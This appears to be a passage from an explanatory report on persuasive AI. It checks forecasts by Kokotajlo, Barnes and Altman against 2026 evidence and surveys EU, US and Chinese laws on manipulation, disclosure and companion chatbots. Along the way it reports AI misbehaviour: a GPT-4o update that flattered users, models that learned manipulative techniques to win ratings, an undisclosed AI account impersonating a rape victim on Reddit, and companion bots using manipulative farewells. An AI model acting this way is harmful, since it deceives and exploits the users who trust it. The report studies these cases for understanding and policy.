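Whether this influence is harmful depends partly on what it replaces. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin (2026) argues that researchers should compare chatbots with whatever people would otherwise have used. The voter with a question about the county judge might have read a local newspaper, copied a party's list of endorsements or left that part of the ballot blank. A slightly biased chatbot answer could be worse than the newspaper but better than the list. A trial that compared it only with a perfectly neutral chatbot would not detect either difference.

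## Forecasts of very persuasive AI, checked in 2026

Some forecasters expected larger effects by now than the small ones researchers have measured in ordinary use. The most detailed forecast came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about superhuman AI. In August 2021, more than a year before the launch of ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had come true, and continued this way to 2026. He admitted that he "had to make a bunch of stuff up" to reach this level of detail.

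### A story about 2026

In the story, AI propaganda takes off in 2024. Russia and other countries use language models to fake grassroots support on social media. Besides testing which headlines get more clicks, political campaigns train models on opinion polls to produce whatever moves readers towards a chosen view. Chatbots also start to "nudge" people. Older chatbots changed the subject when politics came up, but newer ones discuss it naturally, and their training partly rewards them for convincing users of views the company considers better.

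In the forecast, propaganda is much stronger by 2026, and the rules against it are patchy and badly enforced. One rule might cover advertisers but not political campaigns, and another Facebook but not the New York Times. The internet has split into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions. This is partly because few organisations can afford to build large models for censorship and propaganda, so small companies use Google's and accept their political slant.

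| Prediction | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and campaigns use AI propaganda on a large scale | 2024 | Some use, with little visible effect |
| Companies reward chatbots for changing users' political views | 2024 | No known case |
| AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal | 2025 | Happened in 2022, against people who did not know they were playing an AI |
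| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | 2026 | More than a billion people use AI |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | Correct |
| Patchwork regulation | 2026 | Laws do vary widely, as the next section describes |
| An internet divided by ideology | 2026 | Mostly wrong |

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (June 2026), Collier asked Kokotajlo to assess his own story. Kokotajlo was pleased with what he had written about assistants. He said he had "basically missed this" on propaganda, and that it had happened, but less than he had feared.

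Kokotajlo was less sure why. His usual answer had been that governments, companies and campaigns were slow to misuse the technology, but he had begun to doubt this. He also suggested a political reason. In 2021 many technology companies openly leaned left and seemed to influence public debate through their moderation decisions. He had expected them to automate this moderation, and their opponents to leave and build their own internet. Instead, many companies cut back on such moderation, and some sided with Donald Trump. Elon Musk bought Twitter, but plenty of left-wing users stayed. Rival networks such as Bluesky and Truth Social did appear, though he concedes that AI wasn't needed to create them.

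Training a chatbot to change opinions is also technically difficult, because the company has to measure whether each user's opinion has changed and feed the result back into training. Approval is much easier to measure, since users can click a button. The story's account of 2024 is a better match for what happened when OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o on such signals and the model began to flatter users. In that account, developers reward a chatbot for long conversations, find that it has learned to stall, and correct the mistake.

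Kokotajlo is very uncertain, and thinks AI propaganda could be as influential as he predicted without anyone realising, or could have almost no effect. The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, and a company that wanted to influence its users would bias its chatbot slightly and avoid anything as obvious as Grok's remarks about South Africa. Tadepalli describes hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, but doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That is an impression, since nobody surveyed the people who read the posts.

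The eight-week stealth trial by Velez and colleagues, published after the interview, tested something close to a slight tilt and found an effect barely above zero. This should reduce uncertainty about the effect of brief, hidden remarks on a single policy. It is less relevant to networks of fake accounts or to a chatbot that slants its answers on every subject.

### Barnes's three kinds of persuasive AI

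Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*, written the same year, defined three kinds of persuasive AI and gave reasons for and against expecting them within five to ten years. That window runs from 2026 to 2031, so none of them is overdue.

| Kind of AI | What it must achieve with about half of people | Barnes's probability | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They know it may lie and show them fake videos, but after talking to it they trust it above other sources for days | 15% | Untested |
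| Companion (moderately competent) | After some months they are attached to it, and it influences their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% | Some attachment; influence untested |
| Assistant (moderately competent) | They trust it more than their friends on things they can't check, let it filter their information and are locked in to the product | 30% | Partly met |

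Each probability is the chance that the technology would be possible, with about $100 million of dedicated work, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. The probabilities don't refer to the period up to 2031. A low figure could mean that Barnes expected such planning to arrive soon, not that she thought persuasion was hard. She called the numbers "very made-up". Nobody can score them until AI can plan over months. Her example of that ability is an AI that can do 90% of a chief executive's job.

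The American election trial by Lin and colleagues offers some evidence about the highly competent persuader, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. It found a shift of a few points, which falls far short of trusting a chatbot above all other sources. But the trial used three rounds of text, whereas Barnes imagined a charismatic avatar with fake evidence and as much time as the person would give it. Her definition also doesn't require the trust to survive convincing persuasion by another system, so the quick corrections in the conspiracy experiments would not count against such a persuader.

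There is some evidence that people become attached to AI companions. People in the Google DeepMind trial felt closer to a chatbot each day for five days, and companion apps have devoted users. But those users chose to have a companion, so their devotion doesn't show how a typical person would respond to being given one. The standard for influence is also vague, since Barnes herself notes that it is hard to get data on how much partners change each other's views. A proper trial would give companions to randomly chosen people for months and then have the companions argue for assigned opinions. An ethics committee might well refuse this, because the researchers would have to cultivate attachment in order to exploit it.

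The assistant comes closest to existing. Chatbots answer everyday questions competently, and many people ask them for advice, including on how to vote. It is unclear whether half of users trust chatbots more than they trust their friends, or would let them choose what news to read. Lock-in looks weaker than Barnes feared. A chatbot's memory gives people a reason to stay, but participants in the stealth trial could bring a description of their preferences from another AI.

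An assistant could meet this definition without changing anyone's mind. Barnes included it because people who rely on a single adviser would presumably be easy to influence later. The stealth trial gives some reason to doubt this, at least for passing remarks. People trusted the assistant with the hidden aim as much as others trusted the ordinary one, but it barely changed their opinions.

One of Barnes's reasons for expecting persuasive AI early has not held up well. She guessed that persuading most people depended largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and faking empathy and group loyalty, which language models would learn more easily than careful argument. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, facts and evidence worked best. Models turned out to be good at supplying those too, so AI may have become persuasive as soon as she expected, though by a different method.

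Barnes's reasons for doubt included the record of earlier attempts at persuasion. The CIA's MKUltra programme tried to develop extreme forms of manipulation without much success, although she suspected it was badly run. Faked photographs have long existed without causing much harm. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017, and the studies of propaganda she found reported effects of one or two percentage points of the vote. In most of those studies, though, people saw only a few minutes of material a week. Barnes thought the time people have for personal conversation had always limited persuasion, and that AI might remove this limit.

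### Altman's prediction about the order

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" long before it was superhuman in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He gave no dates and did not define either kind of superhuman ability. His prediction was about what AI would be able to do, so the lack of visible effects in the 2026 midterms, which Tadepalli cites as evidence against it, does not refute it.

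On a narrow reading of Altman's forecast, the first event, superhuman persuasion, has happened. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the contests with expert humans definitive and concludes that AI is now better than people at text-based persuasion. On this reading, Altman will be right if superhuman general intelligence arrives well after mid-2026.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts forecast when AI would be able to do nearly all the non-physical work of strong professionals at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened by 2100 and, if so, a date of 2050. Superforecasters, people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments, said 2047. These dates are for matching skilled people, so superhuman general intelligence would presumably come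 later. On these forecasts, the gap Altman predicted between superhuman persuasion and superhuman general intelligence would be more than 20 years.

But such panels have underestimated the pace of AI progress before. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in 2022 experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system did it in July 2025. If superhuman general intelligence came in 2028, the gap would be about two years, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as "well before".

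Nobody has yet shown superhuman persuasion in the broader sense that includes speech, negotiation and relationships that last for months. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, now considers it somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research. The reason is new evidence that AI research is speeding up, which does not imply that persuasion has become harder. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that super-persuasive superintelligences would win over many people, possibly including him. He seems to expect superhuman persuasion and superintelligence to arrive at about the same time.

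A fair test of the broader reading would have to measure persuasion outside online surveys. A charity could divide its donors at random between an AI and its best fundraisers, let both sides write, telephone and take as long as they liked, and compare how much each group had given after a year. Similar contests in sales, diplomacy and the recruitment of volunteers would show how general any advantage was. Altman's forecast would be right only if AI won most of these contests while experts still outperformed it at much other intellectual work.

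### Current estimates

Linch divides persuasive ability into four tiers. The first is the level of a median person, and the second is that of a median professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson making sales. The third is the level of the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy or Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. An AI in the fourth tier would be meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways. In October 2026, Linch's best guess was that AI was between the median person and the median professional.

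Linch's estimate covers a range of abilities, including building relationships, mass persuasion, deceiving people, directing their attention and inventing new ideologies. A typed conversation tests only a small part of that range, so the estimate seems low for systems that beat champion debaters. Linch's later article gives separate estimates, placing AI between professionals and the best humans in experiments, and between median people and professionals in the world at large. Linch adds that most researchers who run such experiments would probably rate AI more highly.

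Part of the case for the lower estimate comes from the labour market. As far as Linch can tell, people in jobs that depend on persuasion use language models about as much as other office workers do. Software engineers, whose tools match professionals on many tasks, adopted them much faster. This is a useful clue, but sales teams, for example, may depend more on their contacts than their arguments, and their clients may dislike talking to a machine.

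Linch also sees signs that experiments understate what models can do. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments of the kind posted on r/ChangeMyView, GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. On the forum, the Zurich researchers' accounts reached about the 98th. But the contractors judged the quality of arguments, whereas forum users rewarded comments that changed their view, and some of those comments relied on invented life stories. Lying may explain the difference. Linch considers the forum result more realistic because anyone using AI for serious harm would probably lie too.

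No panel seems to have forecast persuasion itself, but one has forecast how many people will use AI for company, and so how many a persuasive companion could reach. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys more than 300 specialists in computer science, industry, economics and policy. In 2025, the median expert predicted that 15% of adults would use AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship by 2030, and 30% by 2040. The share in 2025 was 6%. These uses range from having an AI partner to seeking a few kind words after a bad day.

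### Is there a ceiling?

Some people expect AI's persuasiveness to reach a limit not far above that of the best humans. Barnes sets out an evolutionary argument that our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by being easy to manipulate, so natural selection should have produced good defences as well as good manipulators. If so, there should be few easy tricks left for making people act against their interests, especially in a short conversation with someone they have no reason to trust.

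The premise about selection is plausible, but it applies to the conditions in which people evolved. Our ancestors dealt with other humans, who got tired, had limited knowledge and had reputations to protect. Defences suited to human persuaders may work less well against software. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI. The argument also assumes that people do not trust the persuader, which becomes less true as they come to rely on an assistant that is usually right.

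Selection also would not have favoured people who ignored good evidence, since those who learned from others did better. This fits the experiments fairly well, because AI has gained its advantage mainly by supplying information, which people have good reason to accept. Even if the evolutionary argument is correct about hypnotic phrases and secret tricks, it does not imply a low limit on how persuasive someone who knows more than anyone else could be.

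The argument from training data is that models have been trained on a great deal of text about people but have had little practice at changing people's minds with feedback on whether it worked. Mathematics has answers that a computer can check in seconds. But Barnes points out that the quick way to measure persuasion is to ask people what they think straight afterwards, and their answers may not reflect what they believe or what they will do the following month.

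Barnes also calculated that better data would be affordable. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours of people's time, or 30 million ten-minute conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their scoring model on 56,283 conversations, less than a five-hundredth of that number. At Barnes's rate, those would have cost about $190,000. A large AI company could easily pay that and the added cost of follow-up surveys, so the data may be scarce mainly because no company has yet tried hard to collect it. It is less certain that more data would help much, because scoring replies helped commercial models much less than open ones.

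Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them the evidence. A very intelligent AI could be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the other person and itself. Rational persuasion therefore sets a minimum for how persuasive AI could become, and Binder thinks even this minimum is likely to be well beyond human ability.

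The comparison is with a market maker, a trader who is always ready to buy or sell shares and earns the difference between the buying and selling prices. Sellers gain too, because they don't have to wait for a buyer. Something similar is possible wherever people want different things. Suppose one nurse has Monday off and would prefer Tuesday, a second has Tuesday and would prefer Wednesday, and a third has Wednesday and would prefer Monday. No swap between two of them would suit both. A three-way exchange would give each nurse the day they want, but only someone who knows all three preferences can suggest it.

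The number of possible deals grows quickly with the number of people. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and about 50 million for 10,000, and deals among three or more people add to that. A human go-between can keep track of very few of these possible deals.

Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, the future president, who led the Democrats in the United States Senate in the 1950s. The post had so little formal power that his two predecessors had both lost their seats. Senators received committee places largely by seniority, so many had places that did not suit them. Johnson treated all 203 places as tradable and persuaded senators to swap them. He also learned which senators needed campaign money or had to be seen voting a certain way. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they dealt with him because he could deliver what they wanted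 and might not help them again if they crossed him.

This argument avoids the evolutionary objection, because a good offer doesn't exploit anybody. But a deal-maker can get people to do only what benefits them, and many persuaders have a fixed goal. A campaign that wants a particular voter to support a particular candidate may have nothing to offer that voter. Binder's minimum is therefore best read as a claim about how much influence an AI could accumulate. It has little bearing on whether an AI could talk people into an arbitrary opinion, which is what the experiments measured. Johnson also held an office that let him keep his promises. A chatbot can suggest a shift swap, but somebody with authority over the rota has to approve it.

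Within those limits, the danger Binder describes could arise even if nobody is fooled. Each person gains from their own deal with the AI but might still prefer that it not become so powerful. A person who refuses loses the whole benefit and hardly slows the AI down, because everyone else will accept. Competition between AI systems could help by forcing each to take a smaller share, and people might have their own AI to check the offers. But Binder worries that the system with the best information would make the best deals, use the proceeds to learn more, and outcompete its rivals.

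A modest advantage might also be enough if it reached many people. Suppose that 40% of voters use the same assistant, and that it moves one in 100 of them from one side of a referendum to the other. Then 0.4% of all voters switch. Each switch subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin changes by 0.8 percentage points, enough to reverse a result of 50.3% to 49.7%. The stealth trial could not rule out an effect of this size.

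The calculation holds only if one assistant dominates, it pushes everyone the same way, the change lasts until the vote, and no rival pushes back. The company must also be willing to risk being caught. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI companies are probably trying to stay on good terms with all political factions, which would give them a reason not to take that risk.

### Three dates that forecasts run together

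People who disagree about when AI will become very persuasive often have different events in mind. One is AI beating skilled humans in an arranged conversation. AI has already done this in typed conversations on assigned subjects. The contests published in June 2026 included models available in 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so AI probably had this ability before the results were published. Nobody has run an equivalent contest for spoken conversations, so that event can't yet be dated.

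Another is the date when AI can substantially change what people think or do in ordinary use, when nobody has paid them to listen. The forecasts concern lasting changes that serve whoever controls the chatbot, rather than everyday influence such as a restaurant recommendation. To detect such changes, researchers would need to study people using their own assistants, let them leave at any time, and measure their views and behaviour months later. The stealth trial met some of these conditions and found almost no effect. A company with the data to run a better test might not want to publish the result, so this date could also pass some time before outsiders know of it.

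The date when AI persuasion changes a society doesn't have to come last. As in the referendum example, many small effects could swing a close vote even if no single conversation was unusually persuasive. That date would also be the hardest to establish. Bluesky and Truth Social look a little like the divided internet in Kokotajlo's story, and someone comparing the story with the news might have blamed AI for a division that people produced without it.

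Society may also change much later than the technology. Barnes expected companions and assistants to take several years to spread, even once they worked. The expert panel expects about one adult in seven to use AI for companionship daily in 2030, and that share to double over the following decade. If so, any large effect that depends on these relationships would be more likely in the 2030s than before, even if a sufficiently persuasive companion already existed.

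## Laws on disclosure, manipulation and companion chatbots

Legislators began to regulate persuasive AI before researchers had measured how much it changes people's views in ordinary use. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) considered four possible responses: prohibiting persuasive AI, making AI systems identify themselves, requiring them to be truthful, and relying on legal remedies such as liability and consumer protection. They thought each could help but none would be a complete solution.

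They thought a complete ban was unworkable because almost anything can persuade. The Thai government, for example, supports Thai restaurants abroad to try to improve people's opinion of the country. A ban covering every route to persuasion would outlaw a good deal of AI, and a narrower one would leave loopholes. National laws are also hard to enforce against operators abroad.

Many developers release their models for anyone to copy and run, which weakens any such law. In 2023, renting enough computing power to run an open model the size of GPT-3 cost less than $20 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues have since made a much smaller open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. In practice, such laws mainly affect companies that offer chatbots under their own names.

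### The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned only two kinds of harmful manipulation by AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, it did not roll back any rules already in force. It delayed some rules for high-risk systems and added bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

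Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that someone puts on the market or uses. It applies if the system uses a banned technique that distorts people's behaviour and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained these conditions in guidelines that it published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

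The ban covers three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as images shown too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or a weakness. They can count as manipulative even if the person notices them but cannot resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

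A company could break the law by releasing a manipulative model even if it did not intend the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn better ratings in training, as happened in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. The company has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and it took appropriate precautions.

Under the Act, a technique distorts behaviour only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the group concerned. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider the effect on particular individuals instead, which matters when a chatbot manipulates only a few users.

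The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Encouraging someone to injure themselves clearly counts as significant harm, while causing a bruise generally does not.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. A breach also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but authorities do not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

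Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. Partly because the fines are so large, the European Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

### Three test cases

The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to three hypothetical chatbots. The first belongs to a political party and openly argues for a carbon tax. The second is a popular assistant with secret instructions to favour one side in a referendum. The third is a companion app that detects that a widower is lonely and tells him it will feel abandoned unless he buys an upgrade. The table's entries are interpretations, since no court has ruled on such cases.

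| Condition | Open political argument | Stealth campaign | Sales pitch to a lonely user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | No, if the information is accurate | Probably | Yes |
| Distorted behaviour | No | Doubtful if each person barely changes | Yes, if he would not otherwise have bought it |
| Significant harm | No | Hard to show | Depends on his losses and dependence |
| Likely result | Lawful | Probably not banned | Banned only in serious cases |

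The party's chatbot fits the European Commission's description of lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is open about its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information and leaves people free to evaluate it. False claims would weaken this defence. The Commission is inclined to excuse a model's accidental fabrications if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, but less so in sensitive contexts such as elections. In the 19-model experiment, the most persuasive instruction also made some models less accurate. A party that used it without checking the results might struggle to argue that the errors were accidental. Authorities would still have to show significant harm, and voting for a different party is hard to describe as a harm to the voter.

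The assistant in the second case hides its objective, so it probably uses a manipulative technique even though users can read every word. The other conditions are harder to meet. The Commission requires a substantial influence on behaviour, and the stealth trial by Velez and colleagues found an effect barely above zero. The company could still break the ban if the assistant failed to influence users, because the ban also covers systems that have the objective of distorting behaviour. But significant harm must be reasonably likely. The number of people affected counts towards significance, and the Commission also wants authorities to consider indirect harm to society. It is unclear whether thousands of tiny changes of opinion could together count as significant harm.

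The European Commission excludes loneliness from Article 5(1)(b) because anyone can be lonely, although that ban might apply if the widower's age made him easier to exploit. Exploiting loneliness can still fall under Article 5(1)(a). One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot designed to exploit emotional dependency in advertisements and push people into seriously harmful financial decisions. The loss of the widower's savings could meet that standard, but an unwanted €10 upgrade would almost certainly not.

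Ordinary consumer law is more useful for the smaller sum. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority needs to show only that a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it causes significant harm. The Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a distorting way. The directive could therefore apply to a bank's chatbot that describes a savings account truthfully but leaves out the withdrawal fee. It does not cover the stealth campaign, because the company is not influencing a purchase.

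### Proving harm without banning useful persuasion

Critics argue that Article 5 will rarely apply to companion chatbots. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by a law clinic at Sciences Po and the European consumer organisation BEUC, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It attributes this limited reach to uncertainty over which practices count as manipulative and to a harm requirement that often leaves out psychological harm. The Commission's guidelines, however, do cover psychological harm, including harm that may build up over time. The greater obstacle is probably proving that the chatbot caused the harm. If someone becomes depressed after a year of using a companion app, an authority has to separate the app's influence from everything else that happened to them that year.

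A companion can also create the weakness it later exploits. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* calls such weaknesses "emergent vulnerabilities" and argues that they fit badly into laws with fixed categories of vulnerable people. The widower might have been sociable when he installed the app and become dependent on it through months of conversation. His age and income would not have predicted this.

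Lowering the harm threshold would make cases easier to prove, but it could also prohibit persuasion that people want. The European Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help its users stop smoking. They may feel unwell for a while, but the benefit to their health outweighs the temporary discomfort, so the ban does not apply. Without a harm condition, the same chatbot might be illegal.

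A law could also protect such services by relying on consent. The Commission treats a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques as lawful if it is open about them and the user freely agrees. A smoker who asks for help has likewise chosen the goal, whereas the widower did not ask to be persuaded to spend more. The law would still need to deal with consent buried in terms and conditions.

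### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required the providers of many chatbots to ensure that users are told they are talking to an AI. A provider is the company that offers the system under its own name. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that users must receive a clear notice from the start of their first interaction. The duty does not apply where a reasonably observant and well-informed person would find it obvious that they were talking to an AI. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

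Organisations must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters such as politics. They do not need to label it if someone with relevant knowledge has properly reviewed the substance, not just the spelling, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. A campaign could therefore publish hundreds of AI-written articles without labels if it employed people to review them.

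Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July, a notice does not legalise a banned practice. The assistant with secret instructions could announce that it was an AI at the start of every conversation and still break Article 5. The guidelines also exempt systems used solely for scientific research, such as a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. Data protection law and research ethics still apply to such research, and would cover an experiment like the undisclosed one on Reddit.

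California passed a narrower disclosure law, SB 1001, in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law would not cover the Reddit comments, because they were not meant to sell anything or influence a vote. It also would not cover an assistant that is disclosed as an AI but whose political aim is hidden.

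### Whether disclosure weakens persuasion

Burtell and Woodside expected people to remain open to persuasion by systems they knew were AI. Gallegos and colleagues tested this for written messages in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written it, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

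Experiments with conversations also give little sign that a notice protects people. An AI label made no difference in one experiment on conspiracy theories. In Tomaino's experiments it made people easier to persuade, so a notice could make a chatbot more persuasive on matters of opinion.

Revealing the chatbot's purpose may not help much either. In the election trials by Lin and colleagues, chatbots shifted voters' views even though participants knew the AI's aim. In the book experiment, the warning and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on what people chose.

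Disclosure is still useful despite these results, because its main purpose is to let people judge how far to trust what they read. Labels should work best against impersonation, where a message depends on the reader believing that a person wrote it. An AI account that posed as a rape victim on Reddit, for example, could hardly have kept up the pretence if it had disclosed that it was an AI. Labels offer less protection against arguments that persuade through facts, because the facts are equally relevant whoever supplies them.

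### Truthfulness and liability

If chatbots persuade people mostly through factual claims, a more direct response would be to require those claims to be correct. Burtell and Woodside distinguish a narrow duty of truthfulness from a broad one. The narrow duty would prohibit a system from making a claim if it could feasibly have worked out that the claim was too likely to be false. The broad duty would also prohibit misleading people with true statements. The bank's chatbot that omits the withdrawal fee would violate only the broad duty.

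The narrow duty is easier to enforce but would leave much persuasion unregulated. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o could still promote conspiracy theories, though less effectively, when it had to use accurate arguments. Either duty would also need exceptions for fiction and other harmless falsehoods, and somebody would have to decide what was true, which is manageable for a savings account fee but much harder for the effects of a carbon tax. China considered a strict duty in 2023, when draft rules required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final version calls on providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

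Liability law lets people sue after they have been harmed. In 2023, Burtell and Woodside knew of no major lawsuit over persuasion that had succeeded against an AI company. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with most of her lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, but the judge was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a higher court had ruled on the question.

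American consumer protection law already prohibits deceptive business practices, including those that involve AI. But the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, generally ignores vague boasts such as "the best product ever" because it assumes customers recognise them as sales talk. Burtell and Woodside doubt that customers will do so when the boast comes from a trusted personal assistant. A regulator could respond by judging the assistant as it would judge an adviser, but advertising rules were not written for that relationship.

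### Companion chatbots in the United States

California and New York have passed laws specifically on companion chatbots. California's SB 243 defines these as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The table gives the main requirements of both laws as enacted.

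| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Notice that the companion is not human | If a reasonable person might otherwise think it was | At the start (at most once a day) and every three hours of continued use |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol to detect warning signs and refer users to crisis services |
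| Extra rules for children | Reminders every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California's extra rules apply when the operator knows the user is a child. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

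Neither law is mainly about persuasion. An early version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using an app, but the final law does not. A reminder every three hours would not prevent the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied, such as a hint that the companion has one more thing to say, and a notice that the companion is an AI would not make that hint less interesting.

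Other states may go further. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. A Michigan bill that has passed one chamber would cover age checks, emotionally human-like systems and design intended to increase engagement. Other proposals include independent audits and limits on advertising. This is close to the patchwork regulation Kokotajlo predicted.

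At the federal level, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described the states in June as filling a gap left by Congress. Senators introduced two bipartisan bills that summer:

- The SAFE KIDS Act would create national rules on child safety, privacy and parental control for chatbot providers, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
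- A bill by Senators Kim and Husted would require safeguards for parents and stop companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports.

Bills that Congress does not pass before its new term begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers to order seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children.

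### Objections to the American approach

The US Constitution strongly protects political argument, so an American ban on AI that argues about politics would face an immediate legal challenge. Laws that require short factual notices or prohibit misleading advertising are easier to defend in court. This may be one reason the state laws concentrate on notices, crisis protocols and children, and mostly do not regulate persuasion of adults.

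A company that must treat children differently needs a way to identify them, and strict age checks could require adults to prove their age too. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many bills copy age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media policy, where they have not worked well. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and warns that differing state laws would make compliance harder without protecting children.

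Parental controls also have critics. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that another federal bill would impose a single approach on all parents. A rule that suits a ten-year-old might also be a poor fit for a 17-year-old looking for information they don't want to discuss at home.

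A law that defines companion chatbots too broadly could burden homework tutors and customer-service bots, but exemptions can leave out the products that matter most. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state bills so that some of their key products are exempt. People can become attached to a general assistant as well as to an app sold as a friend. A law based on how companies market their chatbots would miss many of these people, which is an argument for basing definitions on what the chatbots do.

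### China's rules on human-like services

China regulates emotional relationships with chatbots more directly. Five government agencies adopted the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction, as Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup* explains, so ordinary customer-service bots and workplace assistants should be exempt. Platforms must not encourage emotional dependency, addiction or excessive use.

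According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, China's measures on AI companions require a provider to assess the safety of its service and file a report with the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The measures also contain provisions for elderly users. Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that they hold providers liable for failing to comply.

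These rules could apply to the companion chatbot that pressures the widower even if he loses very little money, because encouraging dependency is itself a violation. This avoids much of the problem of proof in EU law, but regulators still have to distinguish encouraging dependency from being good company.

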